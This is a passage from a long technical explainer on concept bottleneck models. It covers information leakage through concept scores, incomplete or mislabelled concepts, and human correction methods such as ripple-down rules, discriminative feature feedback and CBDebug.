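Joint training encourages this trick. With the usual logarithmic loss, scores of 0.78 and 0.71 give an average concept loss of 0.30 per infected patient, compared with 0.01 for a confident 0.99. But the label loss falls from 0.69, the loss for a fifty-fifty guess, to 0.03. If the two losses count equally, the 0.66 drop in label loss outweighs the 0.29 rise in concept loss. With enough extra weight on the concept loss, these particular scores would raise the total loss, but scores of 0.97 and 0.99 could encode the same information while adding almost nothing to it.

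Leakage occurs when concept values carry information about the label that isn't part of what the concepts mean. Here, the exact score for "throat infection" also carries information about the allergy. A doctor who compares the two patients sees 0.78 and 0.71, reads both as "probably infected", and can't tell why the predictions differ. Checking concept accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because both scores are on the correct side of 0.5.

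Leakage can also make an accurate correction harmful. If the doctor examines the allergic patient, confirms the infection and sets the value to 1, the formula predicts penicillin with near certainty, because the value she replaced held its only information about the allergy.

In sequential training, the concept predictor never learns from the label, so it isn't trained to produce such a code. But its scores may still differ between the two groups by accident, perhaps because allergic patients have longer records, and the label predictor can use that difference. Independent training prevents this because its label predictor learns only from true concept values of 0 and 1.

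Researchers first attributed leakage to probabilities. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that tells dogs from cats by small differences in its scores for "head" and "tail", which both animals have. Havasi and colleagues found that label predictors do better on predicted probabilities than on true concept values, which fits this explanation. However, Sun and colleagues also report that Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) improved a model restricted to yes/no concept values by adding meaningless concepts. Joint training can turn a spare concept into a signal, for example by switching it on for every allergic patient. Ten spare concepts have 1,024 possible combinations of values, enough to encode a lot about the label.

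### Putting a number on leakage

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* defines leakage as

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula compares how uncertain the label is when someone knows only the true concept values with how uncertain it is when they also know the predicted ones. In the penicillin example, the true values leave one bit of uncertainty for infected patients and none for the others, which averages to half a bit. The predicted scores remove all of it, so the leakage is 0.5 bits. With real data nobody knows these entropies, and most of the difficulty lies in estimating them.

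*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) scores concepts one at a time, which helps to locate a leak. Its concepts-task score measures how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the true concept does. Its interconcept score measures the extra information that predicted concepts carry about one another. A predicted concept with leaked information may still get a low score if it also contains ordinary mistakes, because these reduce what it reveals about the label.

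### An experiment with a known missing concept

In real data, nobody can be sure which concepts are missing or how many labels are wrong. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore generated their own data in *Measuring What Matters*. They drew cartoon robots of two made-up types, Glorps and Drents, and wrote the rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts.

Under this rule, it matters whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat. The robots have ten foot shapes, five of each kind, but only six appear in the training images. One list has seven concepts, including "pointy or flat feet". The other has twelve and is modelled on annotators who describe what they see, so it includes a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes in the training images. An ordinary neural network identified 88% of the test robots correctly. The table shows how a standard concept bottleneck did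 with each list, using the dataset's true values as corrections.

| | "Pointy or flat feet" | Six separate foot shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| After corrections | 92.0% | 85.7% |
| After corrections, familiar feet | 93% | 92% |
| After corrections, unfamiliar feet | 91% | 77% |

Forty percent of the test robots have unfamiliar feet. All six foot concepts are correctly labelled "no" for those robots, so the label predictor has no information about whether their feet are pointy. Of the two concept lists, only the longer one is incomplete, because it lacks a more general concept. A builder who tested both lists only on robots with familiar feet would hardly notice a difference.

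Skirzyński and colleagues also tried three variants that let the label predictor use information beyond the listed concepts. With the incomplete list, none of them beat the ordinary network, even after perfect corrections. In one variant, the concept embedding model, the lists of numbers used for concepts contained the missing information, since a simple classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could recover "pointy" or "flat" from them with 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the run. So leakage can raise accuracy on cases like those in the training data without helping on new ones.

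A low leakage score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's concepts explain its predictions. In a single run with the incomplete list, the concepts-task leakage score was 0.052 for the standard model, 0.098 for the concept embedding model and 0.002 for an "energy-based" variant. The energy-based model scored near zero because, until somebody intervenes, it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

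A simpler test is to replace each score with the model's yes/no prediction, written as 1 or 0. This doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the classifier was relying on the exact scores. In the penicillin example, 0.71 and 0.78 would both become 1, and the classifier would predict penicillin for every infected patient.

Skirzyński and colleagues used this test on a model whose concept labels came from CLIP, a program that scores how well an image matches a phrase. Accuracy on the tested robots fell by 11 points with the model's own answers and by 15 with the true values. For the standard bottleneck with either of the original lists, the model's own answers made no difference, while the true values raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Some of the drop with CLIP may come from the replacement itself, because the test sets each score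 to an extreme value from the training data, and so many extremes may rarely have occurred together when the label predictor was trained.

The same pattern appeared on photographs of 25 bird species. A model with CLIP-labelled concepts identified 85% of the birds, but only 45% after all its concepts were corrected. A model trained on crowd workers' judgements of each photograph improved from 40% to 71% with the same correction. The first model looks twice as good if judged only by its accuracy before correction. This comparison also rests on a single run.

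### Ways to reduce leakage, and what they cost

Rounding every score to yes or no before it reaches the label predictor removes the difference between 0.71 and 0.78, and the penicillin classifier's accuracy falls back to 75%. Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty, such as a score of 0.8 for webbed feet that are hard to see under water. Spare concepts can still encode hidden information after rounding, so it suits short lists where every concept is clearly relevant to the label.

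Sun and colleagues restrict the label predictor as well. A language model lists which concepts go with each class, and the classifier adds up the probabilities of those concepts to get the class's score. Two classes with identical lists always get the same score, whatever the probabilities are. Sun and colleagues report much less leakage, but their training method labels each image only with concepts listed for its own class. This may encourage the shortcut that Saralajew and colleagues found in bird classifiers, where concept scores reflect what is typical of the species.

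A side channel passes unnamed information to the label predictor separately from the concepts, using extra values with no stated meaning. In the penicillin example, the channel could carry the allergy, so the infection score would no longer need to encode it and correcting that score would not erase it. However, nobody can read the channel, and it may still contain the original value of a concept that somebody has corrected. Sun and colleagues cite Havasi and colleagues as finding that a side channel improves accuracy but harms both interpretability and intervention.

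Other models learn how concepts depend on one another. An autoregressive model predicts them in a fixed order and uses each answer when predicting the next:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_k \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} P(c_j \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1})$$

Such a model can represent that a bird with grey wings usually has a grey back, so the label predictor doesn't have to infer this from the decimals. A stochastic concept bottleneck model learns how all the scores vary together, so correcting one concept can update related ones and save the person some work. The update may be wrong for an unusual bird, though. Neither model can add the allergy to the list, because both only relate concepts already on it.

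The remaining option is to ask people for the missing concept. A good way to find it is to show them cases with the same concept values but different labels. A doctor shown two infected patients, only one of whom received penicillin, would probably think of the allergy. Somebody then has to label the new concept in every training case, and a doctor reading hospital records would cost far more than Flock's crowd workers. Failure-based feedback involves asking people for missing concepts whenever the classifier makes a mistake.

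### When the concept labels are wrong

A complete list of concepts doesn't help much if the labels are unreliable. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* measured how much label errors hurt accuracy on CUB by flipping each yes/no concept label in the training data with a fixed probability. The table shows the share of species and concepts that the resulting models got right.

| Concept labels flipped | Independent: species | Independent: concepts | Joint: species | Joint: concepts |
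|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | – | 92.4% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 75.2% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 69.2% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 59.8% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 50.1% | 57.3% |

With independent training, flipping 10% of the concept labels lowered concept accuracy by less than three points but species accuracy by almost 17. A concept accuracy of 93.8% means that about seven of the 112 concept values are wrong, and similar species may differ in only a few. The damage was smaller on a set of 50 kinds of animal, where flipping 10% of the concept labels lowered accuracy by one point and flipping 40% roughly halved it. Wrong species labels did comparatively little harm.

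Joint training seems much more robust at predicting species. With 40% of the labels flipped, it still picked the correct species out of 200 in half the photographs, but its concept values were right only 57% of the time. The most likely explanation is leakage, in which the values still carry information about the species but no longer match their names. They would therefore be of little help to anyone who wanted to check or correct the model. Two models of concept dependence also became unreliable, with concept accuracy falling from about 95% to 60% for the autoregressive model and 62% for the stochastic one. These two used a different network from the models in the table, so they can be compared only roughly with independent training.

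Mislabelling hurt some concepts much more than others. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than the average concept. With 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 66% on these concepts and 99% on the rest. With 40% flipped, it fell to 40% on these concepts and stayed at 99% on the rest. The vulnerable concepts were also important. For 189 of the 200 species, they included all five concepts with the largest weights.

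The paper mentions both rarity and ambiguous meaning as possible reasons why some concepts are more vulnerable. Rarity is the better explanation, because the labels were flipped at random, regardless of meaning. Suppose a concept is present in 50 of 1,000 photographs. Flipping 20% of its labels leaves 40 correct "present" labels and adds 190 false ones, so more than four in five "present" labels are wrong. If the concept is present in 500 photographs, only one in five is wrong. Rare concepts therefore deserve the most careful labelling, or a second annotator.

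Interventions can't fully repair a model trained on wrong labels, because its label predictor also learned from those labels. When every concept was set to its true value at test time, species accuracy was 99.8% for the model trained on clean labels, 95.7% with 20% of the labels flipped and 53.1% with 40% flipped. Mistaken corrections also harmed the models trained on noisy labels much more than the model trained on clean ones.

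Corrections help more when they target the concepts whose scores are closest to 0.5. With 20% of the labels flipped, ten corrections per photograph raised species accuracy from 50% to 82% when a program chose concepts this way, but only to 62% when it chose them at random. Another remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains the model to find weights that can change slightly without making the training loss much worse. It added about four points with 20% of the labels flipped, but only one with 40% flipped.

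Real annotators don't make mistakes at random. In further tests, errors that clustered within groups such as wing colour reduced concept accuracy slightly more than random errors did at high noise levels, and otherwise had similar effects. These clustered errors were also artificial, and none of the tests included a worker who consistently makes the same mistake, such as always calling a rufous belly red.

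### Training that puts less trust in the labels

The usual training loss treats every recorded label as true. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume only that the recorded label is better than the model's own guess. At each step, the model draws a yes or no at random according to its current score. If the draw matches the recorded label, the model doesn't change; otherwise, it moves towards the label as usual.

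Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. An ordinary update is proportional to $1-p$. The new method makes that update only when the draw differs from the recorded label, which also happens with probability $1-p$, so its average update is proportional to $(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.5$, the update shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, but at $p = 0.1$ only from 0.9 to 0.81. The method therefore reduces updates least, proportionally, for labels that the model considers improbable, which late in training are the labels most likely to be wrong.

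Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels disturb their method's updates less than they disturb ordinary ones. But correct labels also produce smaller updates, so the proof alone doesn't establish that the method learns better from noisy data.

Their experiments are more persuasive. In one, they used the certainty ratings in CUB to decide where to add errors. They flipped 10% of the labels that workers were most certain of and larger shares of the less certain ones. A jointly trained model identified 73.3% of species with the ordinary loss and 79.3% with the new one, close to the 80.0% it reached without added errors. The average concept AUC also rose, from 0.876 to 0.913, so the gain probably doesn't come from leakage alone.

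The method helped even without added errors, raising species accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0%. Penaloza and colleagues point out that training programs routinely crop images at random, so an image can lose the bird's tail but keep all its tail labels. The results were less clear for photographs of celebrities, where the model had only six concepts for separating 256 classes. Label accuracy rose from 28.3% to 31.0%, but concept AUC fell from 0.873 to 0.857. Because the concept list was so incomplete, some of the extra accuracy could be leakage.

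### When the person correcting the model makes mistakes

Skirzyński and colleagues also used their robots to test unreliable corrections, by simulating an expert who judges each concept with 80% accuracy. With the complete list, the standard model's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6% if the expert checked at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% if the expert checked them all. The program started with the concept most likely to affect the label, so later checks were likely to help less, and each one could introduce a new mistake.

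It also matters which concepts a person gets wrong. A language model and the simulated expert each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. Averaged over both lists, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, but the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the expert's and the language model's answers for that one concept, the results switched too. An annotator's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how useful their corrections will be.

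### When people supply the rule

All the models in the robot experiments had to learn how concepts determine the label. Sometimes people already know. Skirzyński and colleagues' other benchmark asks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, meaning that each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. This gives 27 concepts, and the rule is that all of them must hold:

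$$y = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_{27}$$

When 30% of the final "valid" or "invalid" labels in the training data were flipped, the highest level tested, an ordinary network lost about 20 points of accuracy and a bottleneck with a learned label predictor lost about five. A bottleneck with the rule built in lost no accuracy because it doesn't learn the rule from those labels. For a task with clear written criteria, such as checking whether a form is complete, it may therefore be better to have people write down the rule than to pay them to label more outcomes.

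A correct rule can still misclassify a board when the concept values are wrong, and one false "no" is enough to make it reject a valid board. When the boards were easy to read, the concept predictor was right about 97.5% of the time, but a quarter of the boards had at least one wrong concept. With blurrier images, concept accuracy fell to 92.3% and the share of boards with an error rose to 59%.

People can also supply a wrong rule. In the robot task, having knees makes a robot less likely to be a Glorp. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined a practitioner who believed otherwise and barred the model from counting knees against that type. Accuracy on the training data fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, which might not cause concern. Accuracy on new robots rose, because the model no longer relied on a concept it couldn't detect. But correcting every concept now added only one or two points, compared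 with about eight before, because the rule had stopped the model from using the concept that people most often needed to correct.

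## How does failure-based feedback work?

A doctor who forgets to list "penicillin allergy" as a concept would probably think of it at once if the classifier recommended penicillin for an allergic patient. With failure-based feedback, she only has to say why one answer is wrong, rather than list in advance everything that bears on the label.

Builders of expert systems had a working version of failure-based feedback by about 1990, three decades before Koh and colleagues trained their bottleneck models. Theorists later worked out how many mistakes a learner has to make in an idealised version, and other researchers have adapted the idea to bottleneck models that are already trained.

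### Attaching an exception to the rule that failed

GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that commented on thyroid blood tests at a research institute in Sydney, had grown to about 650 rules covering sixty diagnoses, and it had become hard to change one rule without breaking others. Compton and Jansen developed ripple-down rules because of this problem. When a ripple-down rule gives a wrong answer, the expert leaves the rule as it is and attaches an exception, which the system checks only for cases that reach that rule.

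The system also stores the case that prompted each rule, called the cornerstone case. When the rule fails on a new case, the system lists the differences between the two cases, and the expert picks one that justifies a different answer. The cornerstone case lacks the property she picks, so an exception based on that property can't change its answer.

Three invented thyroid cases show the procedure. TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, T4 is a hormone the thyroid produces, and thyroxine is T4 taken as a pill. The system starts with one rule that applies to every patient and gives no comment.

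| Case | TSH | T4 | Takes thyroxine | System's comment | Pathologist's comment | Property she picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Low | No | None | Underactive thyroid | TSH is high |
| 2 | High | Normal | No | Underactive thyroid | Borderline, repeat the test | T4 is normal |
| 3 | High | Low | Yes | Underactive thyroid | Dose may be too low | Takes thyroxine |

On case 1, the pathologist mentions the high TSH but not the low T4, so her rule is too broad. Case 2 exposes this. The only difference from case 1 is the normal T4, and she makes that the condition of an exception. On case 3, the T4 is low, so the exception doesn't apply and the system falls back on "underactive thyroid". This time the only difference from case 1 is the pill. The rules now read:

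- No comment, unless TSH is high.
- If TSH is high: "underactive thyroid", with two exceptions, tried in this order:
  - if T4 is normal: "borderline, repeat the test"
  - if the patient takes thyroxine: "dose may be too low".

The pathologist never had to define an underactive thyroid, and she could correct her careless first rule without rewriting it. The drawback is that she may have to add the same condition more than once. The system follows the first exception that applies, so a patient with high TSH and normal T4 who takes thyroxine gets the comment "borderline, repeat the test". If the pathologist wants a comment about the dose in this case too, she has to add the thyroxine condition again under the T4 exception.

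Compton and Jansen justified the method by claiming that experts never explain how they reached a conclusion. Instead, experts justify that it is correct, and they make up the justification to fit the context. The pathologist in the example mentions the pill because she is arguing against "underactive thyroid". If the system had made no comment on that patient, she would probably have mentioned the TSH. If Compton and Jansen are right, an interviewer who asks for general rules gets justifications without the alternatives they were meant to rule out. The remedy is to collect knowledge one piece at a time and store each piece with the case that prompted it.

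The method doesn't depend on "never" being strictly true. The expert's exception works as long as the property she picks separates the cases that need different answers, however she reached her conclusion.

### Two thousand rules from one pathologist

Compton and Jansen rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with about 550 simpler rules and reported that experts could now add ten rules an hour, compared with about two a day before. A larger test followed at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, where a system called PEIRS wrote comments on laboratory results from about 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book that introduces the method to potential users, PEIRS ended up with about 2,000 rules, written by a doctor training in chemical pathology. About 200 were written before routine use began, so the other 1,800 were added at a little over one a day.

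The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS commented on about 100 of them. A pathologist checked each comment. This feedback took little extra work because the pathologist had to read the reports anyway. PEIRS went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't send cases to it.

Members of the same group later founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems. Its customers use more than 800 sets of rules, most of them for laboratory reports, and the largest contains about 16,000 rules. Another set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules to it in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year, or roughly two minutes per rule. That agrees with the company's reported median of "a minute or two". According to the appendix, adding a rule is fast because the pathologist has already noticed what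 is unusual about the case and only has to select it on the screen.

These figures come largely from the company, and Compton owns a small share of it. They also measure use and speed, not how often the comments are right. In all but one of the industrial applications listed in the appendix, someone with previous experience of ripple-down rules had promoted the method, so it doesn't seem to spread easily by itself.

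Researchers at IBM did compare accuracy in one of these applications, which was cleaning up Indian street addresses. They tested ripple-down rules against a commercial tool and two methods that learn from labelled examples. All four did about equally well on addresses from the part of India that had supplied the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from the whole country. A possible reason, according to the appendix, is that the rule writers understood what an address should look like, while the learned models had picked up statistical patterns from one region.

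In PEIRS, every property a pathologist might mention was already in the data or could easily be computed from it, such as the highest of the last five results. Naming a property was therefore enough to ground it, which would not be true of a horse's lack of stripes in a photograph.

### Why is this not a zebra?

Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) turned the idea into a formal protocol called discriminative feature feedback. A learner begins with at least one labelled case, and then each round goes as follows:

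1. A new case arrives.
2. The learner predicts a label and cites an earlier case that had this label.
3. If the label is right, the teacher gives no feedback.
4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and names a property that the new case has and the cited case lacks.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) illustrates failure-based feedback with a photograph of a horse. The learner predicts "zebra" and cites a zebra it saw earlier. The teacher answers that the animal is a horse because, unlike the zebra, it has no stripes.

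Like a cornerstone case, the cited case turns "why is this a horse?" into a comparison. Flock's second stage also drew its pairs from places where the classifier did badly, but in discriminative feature feedback the teacher sees the wrong label and the case cited for it.

To prove anything about the protocol, Dasgupta and colleagues had to assume something about the teacher's answers. In their component model, the cases fall into $m$ groups, called components, which may overlap if they have the same label. Every case in a component has the same label, and for any two components with different labels, some property holds throughout one and nowhere in the other. Write $G(x)$ for the component of case $x$. When the learner gets $x_t$ wrong after citing $\hat{x}_t$, the teacher names a property $\phi$ with

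$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{for every } x \in G(x_t) \\ \text{false} & \text{for every } x \in G(\hat{x}_t). \end{cases}$$

The teacher doesn't have to list the components or even know how many there are, but her answer has to separate the two groups as a whole. "It is facing left" may separate one horse from one zebra, but it breaks the assumption because other zebras face left too. Crowd workers comparing two photographs often name accidental differences like this, such as "yellow shirt", so the assumption is hard for a human teacher to satisfy.

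### Five mistakes about three animals

The learning algorithm keeps a list of rules. Each rule has a label, a case to cite, and a set of conditions that begins empty, so a new rule matches everything. If a case matches a rule with the wrong label, the teacher names a property and the algorithm adds its opposite to the rule's conditions. If no rule matches, the algorithm predicts the label of the first case. If that default is wrong, it creates a new rule for the correct label.

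Suppose the first labelled case is a horse and the other animals are zebras and tigers. An unlucky sequence of photographs might go like this:

| New photograph | Prediction | Teacher's answer | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Horse (default) | Zebra, "stripes" | New rule: anything is a zebra |
| Horse | Zebra | Horse, "no stripes" | Zebra: must have stripes |
| Tiger | Zebra | Tiger, "paws" | Zebra: must have stripes and no paws |
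| Tiger | Horse (default) | Tiger, "paws" | New rule: anything else is a tiger |
| Horse | Tiger | Horse, "no paws" | Tiger: must have paws |

From then on, the algorithm labels every horse, zebra and tiger correctly. It learned more slowly than it could have because it doesn't use the teacher's property when it creates a rule. If it had used "paws" in the fourth round, it would have avoided the fifth mistake.

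Dasgupta and colleagues proved that their algorithm makes at most about $m^2$ mistakes, whatever order the cases arrive in. For a nearly identical algorithm, *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives the exact limit for a teacher who never errs as $m(m-1)$, which is six mistakes with three animals.

The limit follows from counting two kinds of mistake. Each component gets at most one rule, and the component of the first case never needs one because the default covers it. So the algorithm creates at most $m-1$ rules, at a cost of one mistake each. Every other mistake adds a condition to some rule. That condition excludes the whole component of the misclassified case, so the component can never cause a mistake with that rule again. Each rule therefore collects at most $m-1$ conditions, and the total is

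$$(m-1) + (m-1)(m-1) = m(m-1).$$

This count doesn't depend on how many properties the teacher could have named, so the limit stays the same even if the list of possible properties is infinite. A learner that sees only labels has to work out which of perhaps a thousand properties matter, and each extra property is another one that could mislead it. This algorithm stores the properties that the teacher names, so it never has to search through the possible ones.

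The number of mistakes does depend on the number of components, $m$. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) proved that no algorithm can make fundamentally fewer than $m^2$ mistakes in the worst case. With 20 components, the limit is 380 mistakes, and a doctor would have to explain every one. Real sequences of cases are rarely that bad, but the limit suggests that the method suits problems with a modest number of clear groups.

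### Penguins, platypuses and careless teachers

All of this assumes that the teacher never gives a wrong label or a property that fails to separate the components. Even a careful teacher will encounter cases that do not fit simple rules. Dasgupta and Sabato give the penguin and the platypus as examples, and they use the term "exceptions" for both such cases and the teacher's ordinary errors.

Dasgupta and Sabato show that giving each exception its own component can turn a problem with a single component into one with more components than there are properties. This happens because the other components may have to split so that some property separates each piece from the exception. The limit on mistakes then depends on the number of properties after all.

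Their algorithm instead waits for repeated evidence. It counts how often the teacher has named each property against a given rule, and it adds a condition only when the count is higher than exceptions alone could explain. It also deletes rules that attract too many different properties, since these probably began with an exception. If there are at most $k$ exceptions, and at most $s$ of them lead the teacher to name the same property against the same case, the algorithm makes no more than

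$$(m+k)\big((s+1)(m-1)+k+2\big)$$

mistakes. In the worst case $s$ equals $k$, and the limit then grows with the square of the number of exceptions.

Sabato later found that the waiting was unnecessary. Her algorithm adds each condition immediately, just as the original does, and deletes any rule that reaches $m$ conditions. A sound rule never needs more than $m-1$, so a longer one must have come from an exception or picked up a bad condition from one. The new limit is $m(m-1)+mk$. For ten components, the two limits compare as follows:

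| Exceptions | Limit from 2020 ($s = k$) | Limit from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 |
| 5 | 915 | 140 |
| 20 | 6,330 | 290 |

Each exception can still cause as many extra mistakes as there are components. If every component has its own label, Sabato can reduce this to about six mistakes per exception, however many components there are, because the label shows which rule needs repair. When several components share a label, as different forms of one disease might, nobody knows whether the same improvement is possible.

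The difference is just as large when cases arrive at random and a fixed share of them are exceptions. Under the 2020 result, the long-run error rate could be as high as about $m^2$ times that share. With ten components and 1% exceptions, that limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Sabato's algorithm for this setting eventually brings the error rate down to the share of exceptions, here 1%.

### One mistake instead of infinitely many

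Teachers may not think in components, so Bar Oz and colleagues drop the assumption that they do. They describe a teacher by two functions. One gives the label of every case, and the other takes a new case and a cited case and gives the property the teacher would name. A learning problem is then a set of possible teachers that includes the real one.

Bar Oz and colleagues measure how hard a problem is by imagining a game between the learner and an opponent who chooses the cases and the teacher's replies. In every round, the learner predicts a label and may cite any case whose label it already knows, and the opponent tries to make the prediction wrong. The replies must remain consistent with at least one of the possible teachers. The discriminative feature feedback dimension, or DFFdim, is the largest number of rounds in a row in which the opponent can force a mistake, whatever the learner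 predicts and cites. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that DFFdim equals the worst-case number of mistakes made by the best learner that doesn't use randomness.

For example, they calculate the dimension for a looser version of the component model, in which no single property has to separate two components. Each component is defined by a list of properties that all its members have, and cases outside every component share a default label. With $R$ components and at most $M$ properties in each list, the dimension is at most $RM$. Five diseases with three defining signs each would lead to at most 15 mistakes.

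The same measure shows how much the teacher's explanations can help. In one example, each case is an infinite list of yes/no properties, and the label is the value of one of them, but the learner doesn't know which. It starts with two labelled cases, one with every property absent (label 0) and one with every property present (label 1). It keeps predicting 0 and citing the first case until it makes a mistake. The teacher must then name a property that explains the error, and in this problem she always names the one that determines the label. The learner makes no more mistakes after that, so the dimension is 1.

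Without explanations, the learner may never finish. An opponent can always present a case in which half of the remaining candidate properties are present and half are absent, and then declare the learner's prediction wrong. This rules out half of the candidates, but the list is infinite, so infinitely many remain and the opponent can force a mistake in every round.

Feedback prevents only a finite number of mistakes when the list of properties is finite. With 1,000 properties, repeated halving forces nine mistakes from a learner that sees labels alone, and with a million it forces 19, compared with one mistake for a learner that also gets feedback. The example is also unusually favourable, since a single property determines the label and the teacher always names it.

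### How much damage can one wrong answer do?

If the teacher errs in up to $k$ rounds, a simple remedy works for any problem. The learner runs the best algorithm for a perfect teacher, and starts again from scratch whenever it has made more mistakes than a perfect teacher would allow. Each restart means that at least one answer since the previous restart was wrong, so there are at most $k$ restarts. For a problem of dimension $d$, this gives a limit of

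$$(k+1)d + k$$

mistakes. It looks crude, because the learner throws away everything it knows after a single bad answer. But Bar Oz and colleagues construct problems in which no algorithm can do much better. With $d = 10$ and five errors, the simple method makes at most 65 mistakes, and in the constructed problem every algorithm can be forced to make at least 53.

The construction uses secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a secret into pieces that are useless until somebody has enough of them. For instance, the secret could be where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Two points on the line determine this, but one point reveals nothing about it. The properties that the teacher names are pieces of a secret in the same way. If the learner cites the same case in $d$ mistakes, the teacher's $d$ answers together reveal how to label everything, but $d-1$ answers reveal nothing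 beyond the labels. If the teacher gave the cited case the wrong label, the pieces collected by citing it are worthless, but the learner can't discover this until it has made all $d$ mistakes.

Learners that see only labels handle teacher errors better than learners that use discriminative feature feedback. Wrong labels cause extra mistakes, but the number of extra mistakes per wrong label approaches zero as wrong labels accumulate. No algorithm for discriminative feature feedback can guarantee this in general. If the teacher errs in a fixed share of rounds, the learner may also keep making additional mistakes in a fixed share of rounds, however long it trains.

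The result describes a worst case, since no human teacher would give explanations in cryptographic pieces. In the component model, the dimension is about $m^2$, and Sabato's limit adds only $m$ mistakes per exception. The damage from a wrong answer therefore depends on the structure of the problem, and Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which features determine it. The theorems also treat every explanation as equally easy to give and assume that the learner can check any named property in any new case, which for photographs leaves out the work of grounding each property in the image.

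### Reusing a correction

A builder who already has a concept bottleneck may prefer to repair it. Ordinary interventions don't repair it, because the builder would have to make the same correction for the next osprey in shallow water.

In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann and colleagues add a memory to the trained model. The memory stores the model's internal representations of inputs the model got wrong, along with people's corrections. When a new input's representation is close enough to a stored one, the system automatically applies the same correction. If no correction is available, the memory can still flag the input for a person to review. Steinmann and colleagues report that corrections carried over to new inputs in their experiments, including when the test data differed from the training data.

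With this memory, the system would apply the correction "no webbed feet" to the second osprey without anyone's help. But a duck standing in rippling water might have a similar internal representation, and the system would then wrongly label it as having no webbed feet. A stricter similarity threshold would prevent this error, but the system would also fail to correct more ospreys.

Ripple-down rules make it more explicit where a correction applies, because the expert chooses the condition for each exception. With stored corrections, the network's measure of similarity determines which inputs are affected, and nobody has specified in what respect the inputs must be similar.

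### Removing a concept altogether

Some faults recur because the model relies on a concept it shouldn't use. If most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water, a classifier can do well by detecting water, but it will fail on a duck in a field. Correcting "water" for each photograph wouldn't help, because the model may already be right about whether water is present.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) lets a person look through the concepts a model has learned and mark for removal those that have no proper connection with the label. This is failure-based feedback only in a loose sense, because the person reacts to a fault in the model's reasoning and may never see a misclassified example.

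After deletion, the remaining concepts may still contain information about the background, and the model may have made too little use of helpful concepts because the background was so easy to rely on. Retraining on the same photographs solves neither problem, because the link between waterbirds and water is still there. Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, therefore weakens that link before retraining. It has three steps.

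The method first uses the model's own scores for the deleted concepts to estimate how much water, forest and so on each training photograph contains, so nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.

Next, it gives each photograph a weight. The software shuffles the labels to make a second dataset in which background and label are unrelated, then trains a small classifier to tell real pairs of background and label from shuffled ones. If $\eta$ is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled data, the weight is

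$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, half are landbirds, and 95% of each are on the matching background. Waterbirds on land then make up 2.5% of the real data but 25% of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of 10. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of about 0.53. After weighting, the two groups count equally, and water no longer helps predict the label.

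A few photographs with very large weights can make training unstable, so in its last step CBDebug alters some of the low-weight photographs by blending or pasting in images of deleted concepts. For example, it might add bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird on water and keep the label "waterbird". It then retrains the model on the altered and weighted photographs.

### What removal and retraining achieved

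Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on two kinds of model. PIP-Net uses 100 to 200 visual concepts, shown to people as patches of training images. Post-hoc CBM uses about 10 to 30 named concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak", which it detects with CLIP. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the other was to tell cats from dogs when indoor and outdoor scenes were misleading clues. The table shows the percentage of correct answers each model gave on its worst combination of animal and background.

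| | PIP-Net: birds | PIP-Net: cats and dogs | Post-hoc CBM: birds | Post-hoc CBM: cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Concepts removed | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removed, ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Removed, retraining with weights only | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| Removed, full CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

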